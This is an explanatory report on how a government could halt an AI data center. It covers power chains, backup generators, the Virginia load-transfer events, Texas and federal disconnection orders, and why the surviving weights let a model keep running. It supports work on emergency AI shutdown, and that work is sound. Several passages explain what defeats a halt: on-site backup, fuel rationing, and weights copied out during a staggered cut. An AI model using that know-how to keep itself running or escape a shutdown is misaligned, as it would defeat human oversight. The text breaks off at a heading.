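# How a Host Government Could Halt a Data Center: Power, Network, Operator Orders and Seizure

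## How an AI data center runs and what halting it means

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power equipment, cooling and network connections they need. An AI data center uses most of its power for specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train large AI models and then run them for users. Large AI campuses draw hundreds of megawatts, and some announced sites would approach or exceed a gigawatt.

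A government can stop the computing in a data center on its territory by cutting the grid supply, cutting the network links, ordering the operator to stop the work, or seizing the hardware. On September 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered an expert panel to study, among other things, a "kill switch" for advanced AI systems. A federal bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut such systems off, but it has stalled, as The Indian Express (2026) reported. Governments have had little practice at this, so most evidence on the four methods comes from grid faults, cryptocurrency mines, a fire, national internet shutdowns and police raids. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on the plant, wiring and software inside the building.

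### From the substation to the chip

Electricity arrives at high voltage at a substation, where transformers step it down to a medium voltage, commonly between 12 and 35 kilovolts. Switchgear, a bank of heavy breakers, then divides the supply among cables that run to separate parts of the site. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), a planning study from the US Argonne National Laboratory, describes the rest of the chain as a set of identical blocks. Each block has a transformer that lowers the voltage again (480 volts is typical in the United States), a switchboard, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and a dozen power distribution units. The UPS uses batteries and electronics to fill any gap in the supply. The distribution units split the current among the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. Power supplies in the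 rack turn alternating current into direct current, traditionally at about 48 volts, and small converters next to the chips lower that to less than one volt.

Backup generators, usually diesel, connect to the power chain inside the block, at an automatic transfer switch upstream of the UPS. When the grid fails, the batteries take the load without interruption. If the fault lasts, the generator starts, the transfer switch connects the block to it, and backup power continues for as long as there is fuel. In traditional data centers, the batteries usually carry the load for only a few seconds before the generators take over, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage. AI sites may install bigger batteries, in some cases big enough to replace the generators.

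Challa and colleagues' planning template for 100 megawatts of computing has 40 blocks, each with its own generator and transfer switch. Together the blocks have 160 UPS modules and 480 distribution units, all behind four large transformers. Real sites add spares or arrange the equipment differently. The utility can cut outside power to such a site by opening a few breakers at the substation, but the 40 generators then start.

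On-site generation is a power plant, usually gas-fired, that supplies the data center in normal operation rather than as backup. It typically feeds the site's own medium-voltage network, above the blocks, either alongside the grid connection or in place of it. If a site has no grid connection, a government cannot halt it by cutting grid power.

*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a shift in newer designs toward distributing direct current through the whole building, at 800 volts for example, with generators and batteries connected directly to that circuit. It also describes designs in which batteries inside individual racks replace the central UPS. A person trying to disconnect every source by hand would have to deal with batteries in hundreds of racks instead of one battery room. Many buildings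 have an emergency power-off control that disconnects the computing equipment from every supply, including the UPS.

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. NVIDIA's guide to its DGX B300, a server with eight AI chips, lists a power draw of 14.5 kilowatts and an equivalent heat output. Fans, along with liquid loops in the densest racks, carry the heat to chillers or cooling towers. Cooling also uses electricity. Challa and colleagues use ratios in which cooling and other overheads add 10 to 30 percent to the computers' power draw. Servers overheat if they lose cooling while they still have power.

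### Networks and the software that assigns work

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, describes in detail a working cluster of 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA chips. The Korean company Upstage used the cluster to train a language model with 102 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The machines use three physically separate networks. One links the chips so they can work on a single calculation, one connects the servers to shared storage, and one carries management traffic.

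Separate cables, leased from or run by telecom carriers, connect the data center to the outside world. They bring in users' requests and let staff log in remotely, and a model's weights can leave by the same route. Cutting them separates users from a model immediately but need not disturb a training run. At Lablup's cluster, even the storage network carried almost no traffic between saves, because each server had read its training data into its own memory at the start.

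A scheduler assigns jobs to machines. It must assign all the servers for a large training run at once, because the chips exchange results at each step and one slow server stalls the rest. Lablup's scheduler gave a 60-server job all 60 servers or none, and automatic restarts kept failing when fewer were available. Taking out a few racks can therefore stop a training run, at least until its engineers reconfigure it for fewer machines. The same loss disrupts serving a finished model to users far less, because each copy works independently of the others.

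A fault in control software can also make a whole fleet fail at once. According to OpenAI's report on its outage of December 11, 2024, the company ran hundreds of clusters around the world under Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers. Kubernetes has a control plane, which administers the machines, and a data plane, where OpenAI serves its models. That afternoon OpenAI rolled out a new monitoring tool that caused thousands of servers to make resource-intensive requests at the same time, which overwhelmed the control plane in most of the large clusters (OpenAI, quoted in Willison 2024). Every OpenAI service degraded or went down, and full recovery took more than four hours. The outage was accidental and did not involve the grid or the cables. A deliberate stop would look different, but the outage is decent evidence that people who can push software to every cluster can stop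 more machines, and faster, than anyone operating a circuit breaker.

Staff can also manage the hardware remotely. Each DGX B300 contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port that works even when the server's main processors are off. An operator can therefore shut down thousands of servers, and start them again, from a desk.

### Where the weights are, and what a power cut erases

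A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with that file, the software to run it and enough suitable chips can run the model. A working data center usually holds copies of the weights in several places, and only some of these copies survive a power loss.

| Where the copy sits | Example of capacity | After a loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | 288 GB per chip, 2.3 TB per server (DGX B300) | Erased |
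| Server memory | 2 TB per server (DGX B300) | Erased |
| Local flash drives | About 31 TB per server (DGX B300) | Intact |
| Shared storage | About 2,250 TB (Lablup's cluster) | Intact |
| Other sites | Whatever the developer keeps there | Intact, and possibly in use |

Chip memory and server memory are volatile, meaning they lose their contents when the power is cut. Flash drives and disks keep theirs for years. The flash drives in NVIDIA's server can encrypt their contents, so a copy of the weights may survive a power cut but be unreadable without the key. After a restart, the server loads the weights from the drives into server memory and then into chip memory.

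The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes (one terabyte) and would fit on an ordinary portable drive. For the model to run at normal speed, the weights have to fit in chip memory. At 288 GB per chip, one copy needs four chips (1,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 3.5), which leaves roughly 150 GB for the data of ongoing conversations. Older chips hold less. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a real model of this size and format, and vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide*, instructions for a popular serving program, gives 16 NVIDIA H800 chips in two servers as the smallest deployment for long inputs. Commercial services spread a model over more chips than the minimum to handle more requests. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on 128 chips.

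Reloading that terabyte from drives in the same server would take 40 seconds at 25 GB per second, the combined read speed of the four flash drives used in *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of start-up times in vLLM. Ordinary loading software is slower than the hardware allows. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed two standard loaders on a model that takes up 805 GB on disk and got 73 and 117 seconds, which scales to about 90 and 145 seconds for a terabyte. To start a service, the software also has to compile code and test its memory use, and *InstantInfer* (2026) measured about 300 seconds in all for models above 400 billion parameters. A whole building takes longer to recover from a blackout, because servers must boot first and many of them can do little useful work until the network and shared storage are up. But the model itself is minutes away from running once the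 power returns. If one copy is still live in the rack, copying it is faster than reloading from drives. Zhu and colleagues copied a larger model from chip to chip in about a third of a second.

The example also shows why shutting down most of a data center may not stop a model. If 100 megawatts went entirely to DGX B300 servers, it would power about 6,900 of them, containing about 55,000 chips. (Real sites would have fewer, since storage and network equipment also need power.) If a halt stopped 99 percent of the chips, the remaining 550 could still hold more than 130 copies of the trillion-parameter model. This would cripple a commercial service but leave ample capacity for someone who needs only one copy.

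### Checkpoints and failover

Engineers protect an unfinished training run with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights and the other values needed to resume training. During the main phase of the run that Lablup recorded, the software saved a checkpoint about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, so a power cut at a random moment would have erased a little over an hour of progress on average. Loading a checkpoint after a stop took a median of 31 minutes. On very large clusters, the chips must also set up their connections again, which adds a further delay. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites up to 1,000 seconds for that step with 2,048 chips.

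Developers tolerate this because their machines fail often anyway. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, according to Lablup, or about one every three hours. Losing a whole building is rarer, and some checkpoint systems handle it less well than a broken chip. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps small, frequent checkpoints in the memory of the same server and its neighbors, and moves complete ones to remote persistent storage in the background. A blackout would erase everything in memory and send the run back to the last complete checkpoint in storage. Even then, the developer would lose only time and money, because the run could continue at the same site or at another with enough chips and access to the files.

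For a model already in public use, the equivalent protection is failover. The developer runs copies at several sites, and routing software checks which sites respond. When one goes down, requests in progress there fail and new ones go to the other sites. Those sites already have the weights, so nobody has to move them. If the remaining sites don't have enough spare capacity, users face delays or refusals.

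Switching to another region does not always go smoothly. On December 26, 2024, power failed in a data center that a cloud provider ran for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, more than 90 percent of requests to ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and many of its programming interfaces failed, though the text completions interface kept working. Most services took four and a half hours to recover, and ChatGPT took more than seven. The weak point was the databases, which OpenAI had copied to other regions but could not switch over for a whole region without manual work by the cloud provider. A government that can reach only one site might therefore disrupt most of a worldwide service for several hours, but it should not count on this, since OpenAI announced right after the outage that it would bring the switchover under its own control.

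### Four senses of "halt"

"Halt" can mean several things, and the difference decides whether a given measure has worked.

In the weakest sense of halting, the data center is cut off from outside networks. Users cannot reach the model, and nothing running inside can reach other computers, while the chips keep running. This may be enough if the government is worried about an AI system attacking networks elsewhere, but it would not stop a training run.

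In a stronger sense, halting a data center means stopping its computing. The chips are idle or powered off, but the weights and checkpoints remain on the drives. As the example above shows, the operator could have the model running again within minutes of regaining power.

A halt is even stronger if the site cannot restart without permission. This requires someone other than the operator to control something the site needs to restart, such as the only power supply, the encryption keys or the machines themselves. A promise not to restart is weaker than any of these halts, but it may be all that an order produces.

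Halting a model in the strongest sense means that it cannot run anywhere else either. Action at one site can achieve this only if every copy of the model is there. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that in an emergency, shutting down AI systems confined to data centers would be "relatively technically straightforward". They doubt that shutdown is feasible at all for a system that has spread widely to personal computers. The first judgment seems right about the electrical engineering, but it is too optimistic about what a single government could do, since that government may have authority over only one of a dozen data centers that hold the model.

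### Measuring a halt, and finding the right switch

Cutting the grid supply, cutting the network, ordering the operator to stop and seizing hardware can be compared on speed, reversibility and completeness. Speed is the time from order to effect, reversibility is the cost and time of undoing the step, and completeness is the share of the computing that it stops. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, opening a breaker at the substation takes effect immediately and is easy to undo, but if the backup generators start as designed, computing continues until they run out of fuel. Easy reversal is useful after a false alarm, when the government will want the site running again the same day, but it is a risk when the danger is real and the government needs to be sure that nobody else can turn the site back on.

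All three depend on whether the order reaches the people who control the relevant switch, and in an AI data center they may work for different companies. The operator runs the building and its machines. The developer trains or serves the model, and may be the operator or a tenant. A shared building can also have a landlord who rents out floor space and manages power and cooling, while the tenants own and run the servers. The landlord can open breakers and shut off generators but normally cannot log in and end a particular job. The developer can end jobs there and at its other sites, even without access to the breakers.

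For Lablup's cluster, SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Upstage developed the model, Lablup provided the scheduling software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. An order to SK Telecom to turn off the servers would have stopped the training run but not affected any checkpoints that Upstage kept elsewhere. An order to Upstage could have covered those as well, if Upstage obeyed. If the developer is a foreign company with no staff in the country, the host government may be able to compel only the operator or the landlord. In that case, it can stop the machines in its territory but do little else.

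## Virginia, 2024 to 2026: data centers that left the grid and kept computing

When a utility cuts a data center's grid supply, what happens next depends on the data center's batteries and generators. The best large-scale evidence on how these behave comes from northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, a grid disturbance there led data centers to switch more than a thousand megawatts to backup power, which engineers call a load transfer. The data centers' own protective equipment made the switch each time, without an order from any government or utility.

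### July 22, 2026

The largest transfer began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a 230-kilovolt line belonging to Dominion Energy, the local utility, short-circuited in Ashburn, Virginia. PJM Interconnection operates the wider grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's findings alongside Dominion's, which are still preliminary. One of the line's conductors had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Breakers disconnected the line within two or three AC cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, as they should.

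Short circuits on overhead lines are often temporary, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away. Breakers therefore switch the line back on automatically to test whether the fault has cleared, which engineers call reclosing. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage nearby. In Dominion's log, the line opened at 07:56:09, reclosed immediately and tripped again. The breakers at its two ends attempted reclosing again at 07:56:25 and 07:56:30. At 07:56:33, Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 megawatts of load. After two final attempts at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, the breakers stayed open, and at 07:57:40 another 1,099 megawatts of load left the grid.

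PJM attributes the second loss to the first. When nearly 3,000 megawatts of demand disappeared, the voltage on the surrounding grid rose, which triggered transfers at more data centers. The reclosing attempts may also have contributed, since the second loss came only ten seconds after the last of them.

Published figures for the total differ because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
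|---|---|
| More than 3,000 MW | Early press reports, from PJM data |
| 3,779 MW | Fall in demand across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 3,928 MW | Peak imbalance between supply and demand in PJM |
| 4,069 MW | Dominion's two losses added together |

The two losses add up to more than the fall in demand, probably because some data centers had returned to the grid before the second loss and other customers' demand kept changing. The imbalance depends on power plant output as well as demand. The two companies' clocks also differ slightly. PJM's reading of 96,205 megawatts is from 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second loss in Dominion's log. Both companies put the total at roughly 3,800 megawatts.

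The data centers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes. Some neighboring data centers had stayed on grid power throughout. Dominion's two main data center areas have peak loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts. If both had been at their peak that morning, about 60 percent of their combined load would have left the grid, while the rest stayed on through the same dips. The difference presumably comes from equipment and settings, which vary from building to building.

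### The earlier transfers and the three-dip rule

The first of the three transfers, on July 10, 2024, involved about 1,500 megawatts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated it. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a lightning arrester failed on another 230-kilovolt line, and repeated reclosing produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of the lost load. In the NERC presentation *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate data center loads of 2 to 85 megawatts each, at 25 to 30 substations.

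Most of that load, about 1,260 megawatts, dropped off at the third voltage dip, some 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. Data center owners told NERC that some sites have a control that counts voltage dips. Typically, if it registers three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The utility's reclosing sequence therefore triggered a lockout that was not meant to respond to reclosing.

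PJM also puts the transfer of February 17, 2025 at about 1,500 megawatts. In July 2026, the first four voltage dips came within about 21 seconds, and the first big loss followed three seconds later. That timing would fit the same rule, but so far PJM has said only that the cause was probably how data centers respond to voltage dips.

### How backup power takes over

In a building with a central UPS, the sequence runs as follows.

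1. The UPS continuously measures the voltage of the incoming supply. Settings vary, and where planners in Texas don't know them, the state's grid operator has them assume that a site leaves when voltage stays below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds. The dips in 2024 were deeper and longer than that.
2. When the voltage leaves the permitted range, an electronic switch disconnects the grid in a fraction of a cycle. The batteries take over, and the servers see no gap.
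3. If the grid voltage recovers at once, the UPS normally moves the load back. If the voltage stays low, or the dip counter has locked the site onto backup, the generators start. Once they are up to speed, transfer switches connect them, and they supply the UPS in place of the grid.
4. When the grid is stable again, the controls or the staff return the load to it, and the generators shut down.

NERC describes central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts and small in-rack units of 3 to 4 kilowatts, both of which follow this pattern. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel instead of a battery. The flywheel keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts and engages. After even a brief dip, these systems usually stay on diesel until staff transfer the load back by hand.

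If a government cut the supply by opening a breaker at the substation, equipment in any of these designs would respond as it does to a voltage dip, except that the dip wouldn't end. A site with working backup would keep computing. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the facility normally carries on without losing a transaction. That describes what happens when the equipment works, and neither PJM nor Dominion measured how many servers stayed up on July 22. Some generators may have failed to start. Cooling is another weak point, because its motors and controls are also sensitive to voltage and may not be on the UPS. Still, transfers on this scale would be hard to explain unless backup systems worked largely as designed.

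Manual reconnection also affects how quickly a government can undo a cut. Closing the breaker makes grid power available again, but a locked-out site stays on its generators until its staff reconnect it. After a false alarm, the site would burn more diesel and take longer to return to the grid, but its computing would continue.

### How long the fuel lasts

Grid power was still available during the Virginia transfers, so operators could return to it when they were ready. The transfers tested whether backup power would start, but not how long it would last.

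A data center in the same part of Virginia ran on backup power for longer in 2025. CBS News' *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations* (2026) reports that a substation failure that June left a Microsoft site in Leesburg running 62 emergency engines for seven days. In Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*, a county supervisor said generators ran for four or five days after a substation fire that summer, apparently the same event. A week is unusually long, since the Inside Climate News article cites a report by Virginia's legislative research staff, who found that nearly all outages at data centers lasted between one and five hours.

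A site that draws 100 megawatts, including cooling, burns about 7,000 gallons of diesel an hour when running on generators. A gallon contains about 38 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator, at a little under 40 percent efficiency, produces roughly 14.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from it (100,000 ÷ 14.4 ≈ 6,900). Operators rarely publish tank sizes, but tanks are commonly designed to hold enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours at full load. For this site, that is 168,000 to 336,000 gallons, or 4,200 to 8,400 gallons for each of the 40 generators in the Argonne planning template.

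If the utility cut the grid supply but fuel trucks kept coming, the site could run for as long as its engines lasted. Stopping the deliveries would limit it to a day or two at full load. Police at the gate could enforce this fairly easily, because a large road tanker carries about 8,000 gallons and the site would need a delivery roughly every 70 minutes. In Leesburg, trucks probably had to refill the tanks during the week, unless that site had far more storage than usual.

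The operator can hold out longer against a fuel blockade by rationing. The table shows how long 336,000 gallons would last if the staff shut down most of the site and moved fuel to the generators still running. The figures are not adjusted for the lower efficiency of diesel engines at light load.

| Load kept running | Fuel per hour | Endurance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 7,000 gallons | 2 days |
| 10 MW | 700 gallons | 20 days |
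| 1 MW | 70 gallons | 200 days |

One megawatt would power roughly the 1 percent of chips left running in the earlier example, enough to run more than a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model. Even if nobody moved any fuel, a single generator with a full 8,400-gallon tank could carry that load for five days. A blockade would end a large training run within days but would be a poor way to stop someone who only wants to keep one model running. To stop that person sooner, the government would need somebody inside the building to shut down the generators and the UPS.

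Environmental permits legally restrict generator use. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2025) allowed the Leesburg site 100 generators of 3,100 kilowatts each, plus a few smaller ones, but capped their combined fuel use at 665,850 gallons a year. A 100-megawatt load would use that much fuel in about four days. The cap did not stop the generators from running for the week, and the state fined Microsoft nearly $2.5 million the following year. The permit may be more useful as a source of information, because it lists the engines and requires a meter on each generator that continuously records fuel use. Inspectors could use those records to check which generators had been running.

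### AI halls with no backup for the chips

Some AI data centers would stop at once if they lost grid power. Microsoft built its Fairwater site near Atlanta for large AI workloads, and says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that the local grid is reliable enough for it to forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution "for the GPU fleet". Dual-corded distribution gives each server two separate power feeds. Without it, a single breaker can cut power to everything downstream.

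If the utility opened the breakers to such a site, the chips would lose power almost immediately, because server power supplies store only enough energy for a small fraction of a second. Microsoft installed some energy storage at the site to smooth out the power swings that large jobs cause. This might power the chips briefly, but Microsoft does not give its capacity or describe it as backup. Microsoft's statement covers only the GPUs, so the computers for data storage, networking and management may well have their own backup and stay on.

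Leaving out generators and batteries makes economic sense for training because it saves money and lets Microsoft open a site sooner. A run that saves regular checkpoints loses about an hour of work in a blackout, and Microsoft expects few blackouts. It aims for power that is available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. The case is weaker for a service with paying users, who would notice every interruption.

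It is unclear how many AI sites follow this approach, and some have done the opposite. Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, has a 300-megawatt gas plant on site to supplement the grid, according to *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026). A government can't tell from the presence of AI chips whether a grid cut would stop a data center in milliseconds or leave it running for days. It would need the electrical drawings, ideally before an emergency. Even a cut at Fairwater might only move the work, because Microsoft has linked the Atlanta site to its sister site in Wisconsin and to older supercomputers over a dedicated network.

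### What a sudden cut does to everyone else

Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. When several gigawatts of load vanish, steam and gas keep driving the turbines just as hard, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises until power plants reduce their output. On July 22 the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, compared with the normal 60. The peak in 2024 was 60.047 hertz. The July 22 event involved two and a half times as much lost load and raised the frequency about twice as much. Plants already running at their minimum output cannot reduce it further, so the others have to make the whole adjustment.

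Voltage also rises, most strongly near the lost load. Current flowing through a line lowers the voltage along it, and utilities compensate with capacitor banks, which raise the voltage. When the load disappears, the voltage drop shrinks but the capacitors are still connected. After the second loss on July 22, three capacitor banks were disconnected within 35 seconds, some automatically. By 07:59:55, Dominion had also connected two reactors, which lower voltage. PJM brought supply and demand back within permitted limits in nine minutes. The grid suffered no serious harm, though Uptime Intelligence's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) reported effects on power quality in several states.

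NERC points out that grid operators have traditionally planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, not for an equally sudden loss of demand. A government that ordered utilities to cut off many data centers at once would deliberately cause a sudden loss of demand, probably a bigger one than on July 22. High voltage could damage equipment or push other customers' machines offline, as it did with the 1,099 megawatts. If enough power plants then tripped to avoid damage, the surplus of power could turn into a shortage. The order would also not stop the computing at sites with generators.

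It would be safer to cut the sites in groups, alternate between areas, and have power plants reduce output to match. PJM absorbed a loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in 2024 without a threat to reliability. As a rough illustration, cutting 10,000 megawatts in blocks of that size, ten minutes apart, would take seven steps and about an hour. Grid engineers might manage it faster with advance notice, because they could lower generation beforehand. Smaller grids can absorb less. The July 22 loss was just under 4 percent of PJM's demand, and the same share of a 10,000-megawatt national grid would be 380 megawatts, which a single large AI campus can draw.

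NERC warns that large loads should also reconnect at a controlled rate, because a sudden jump in demand strains the grid too. Operators can switch to backup power in an orderly way when asked, but this leaves the computing running. The US Energy Department told data centers to make this switch during the July 2026 heat wave, according to Hale (2026) in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*.

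Texas has required large computing sites to stay connected through brief voltage dips since August 1, 2026, and PJM expects national standards on the same point in 2027. These rules should reduce the number of data centers that leave the grid by accident, but they won't keep a site connected once a utility has opened the breaker, or lessen the effect of a deliberate cut on the grid. According to Power Magazine, NERC has also asked grid planners to collect UPS settings, reconnection times and ramp rates from large sites. A government would need much of the same information to work out a safe sequence for cutting sites off.

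A staggered power cut warns the operators at the end of the list. An hour is plenty of time to save a checkpoint or send the weights elsewhere. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so a government that wanted to keep copies from leaving would have to cut the network links to every site before it opened the first breaker.

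## Texas and federal orders to take data centers off the grid

The data centers in Virginia left the grid automatically, but a utility can also disconnect one deliberately. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires utilities to prepare for this, and in 2026 the US Energy Department repeatedly allowed grid operators to order data centers to switch to their own generators. Both measures are meant to prevent blackouts when electricity runs short. A government that wanted to cut power to an AI data center would probably have to use the same control rooms and breakers.

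### How a utility disconnects one customer

A large data center usually takes its power directly from the high-voltage transmission network, through a substation on or beside the site. Circuit breakers on the utility's side connect that substation to the grid. Staff in the utility's control room watch these breakers around the clock and can normally open them remotely. A breaker interrupts the current within a few hundredths of a second of receiving the signal. If the remote link is down, a crew has to drive out and open the breaker there.

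Large sites usually have at least two incoming lines, so that one fault doesn't black them out, and each line may have two breakers at the substation. Opening only one breaker might not affect the site. Control room staff need a list of every breaker that feeds the site and must check which neighbors share the same lines.

If a customer's equipment is dangerous, the utility can disconnect it without asking anyone. In a power shortage, a grid operator such as PJM or the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of Texas, tells each utility how many megawatts to drop. The utility then chooses which breakers to open and opens them. A government order to cut off one particular data center would therefore have to reach the utility's control room, no matter who else received it.

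An open breaker is easy to close again, so for a longer disconnection a crew also opens the isolating switches next to it, which leave a visible gap in the circuit, and padlocks them so that nobody inside the data center can close them. To restore service, the crew removes the locks and closes the switches, the control room closes the breakers, and the site's staff reconnect transformers and load in steps. This might take minutes if the utility used only the breakers, or a few hours if a crew has to return.

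### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

When ERCOT cannot match supply to demand, it orders utilities to cut off some customers, a step called firm load shed. Utilities have traditionally done this by switching off neighborhood circuits. According to Utility Dive, millions of Texas households lost power during the winter storm of February 2021 while nearby industrial sites kept running. The Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 6*, which includes three measures to address that problem.

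| Measure | Sites covered | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced curtailment | Customers at transmission voltage, connected after December 31, 2025 | Firm load shed | The utility curtails the site's load |
| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 MW, with backup for at least half their demand | A shortage that remains after ERCOT has used nearly all its market services | The site runs its generators or reduces its load |
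| Paid reduction | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | An expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The site reduces its load until the emergency ends |

The statute sets no minimum size for forced curtailment, although press summaries, including Utility Dive's, have described it as a rule for sites of 75 megawatts or more. The rule covers every transmission-voltage customer connected since the start of 2026, except critical natural gas facilities and industrial customers for whom an outage would be dangerous. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's summary, gives the same interpretation. The lack of a minimum matters for AI because a 40-megawatt site could power about 22,000 AI chips, using the same ratio as in the earlier 100-megawatt example.

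The law requires each utility to have a protocol for curtailing the customer, with "any necessary equipment or technology" installed before the customer connects. It doesn't explicitly require a remote switch, although people often describe it that way. Depending on the site, the utility could use a breaker operated from its control room or phone the data center's staff. The utility must also confer with the customer where feasible to coordinate the reduction. That makes sense in a heat wave, but in an AI emergency it would warn the data center's operator.

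The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted interconnection standards for large loads on September 18, 2026. DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) reported that the commission had dropped a nonrefundable fee from its March proposal and given sites more time to start drawing power. Neither change affects whether a utility can cut a site off. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) lists a mandate that new data centers reduce their power use quickly when ERCOT tells them to. In it, the commission and ERCOT also ask the legislature to clarify their authority to set further reliability requirements, so they apparently doubt how far it extends.

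Utilities can also physically disconnect older data centers, but the law does not require them to prepare a protocol for each one. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audits 474 gigawatts of requests, so the number of sites with a protocol may grow slowly at first.

The most specific requirement so far applies to a 260-megawatt AI data center that Crusoe is developing beside an existing Texas wind farm of about the same capacity. Senate Bill 6 makes the commission review such arrangements. This is the second data center planned there, and the two would need about 525 megawatts in total. Utility Dive reported that on July 23, 2026, the commission ordered that the new data center be able to shed its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, using a physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable,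 and the operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. Crusoe and Ensign, which plans to run the site, had argued that forcing all of it offline was disproportionate.

This is close to a working off switch for an AI data center, with a deadline and a breaker. But it only cuts grid power, and the order may encourage the operator to prepare for that. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, said the design "now essentially requires full backup capacity", meaning enough to run the site off-grid for a meaningful period. He called this an untested assumption. If he is right, a rule that makes data centers easier to disconnect will also make it harder to halt their computing that way.

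### Federal orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Secretary issue temporary orders to keep the grid running in an emergency. The Energy Department has mostly used it to let power plants run at full output, exempt from pollution limits. During a large storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright also began using it to let grid operators direct large power users, including data centers, to switch to their own backup generators. According to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*, the department issued six such authorizations between May and late July, some of them extensions, for PJM and for Southwest Power Pool, whose grid runs from Montana to Louisiana.

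An order of this kind allows the grid operator to move data centers to backup power but does not require it to. In early July, when PJM's demand set a record, PJM warned data centers and other large users to be ready to switch to backup within 15 minutes. It did not end up needing them to switch, so the department's July heat-wave order did not force any data center off PJM's grid. In late July, PJM and Southwest Power Pool told Hoplamazian that they had never used the authority.

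The department issued another order on October 12, this time because warm weather coincided with power plant maintenance outages. Hayek (2026), in *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*, reported that PJM expected outages of 61,591 megawatts and demand of about 111,500 megawatts on October 13. The order took effect that day, two days after PJM applied, and ran through October 16. It allowed PJM to call on backup generators before or during the highest level of grid emergency, and to have transmission owners and local distribution companies carry out its instructions. Press reports from the start of that period do not show whether PJM used this authority.

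Even if PJM had used it, the computing would have continued on backup power. These orders are meant to free up grid power for other customers by running generators that normally sit idle. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. Emissions during these emergencies do not count toward a site's limits, so an order removes one legal obstacle to computing without the grid. By contrast, the backup provision in the Texas law expressly does not authorize anyone to break emissions rules.

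The early July warning is still useful evidence on speed, because PJM evidently had a way to reach large users and considered 15 minutes a realistic time for an orderly switch. Reaching the right sites should become easier with a registry that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM, approved on October 9. It covers customers that draw 50 megawatts or more and lists each site's location, source of supply and schedule for increasing its load. On the same day, FERC rejected a PJM plan that would have let large users connect without matching new power supply if they agreed to curtailment before grid emergencies. PJM therefore still has to rely on other powers, such as short-lived federal orders, to move the listed sites off the grid.

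Using section 202(c) to cut power to an AI system would probably lead to a court challenge, which could delay the cut. In September a federal appeals court threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open, and described the statute as "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop."

### On-site power plants and their gas

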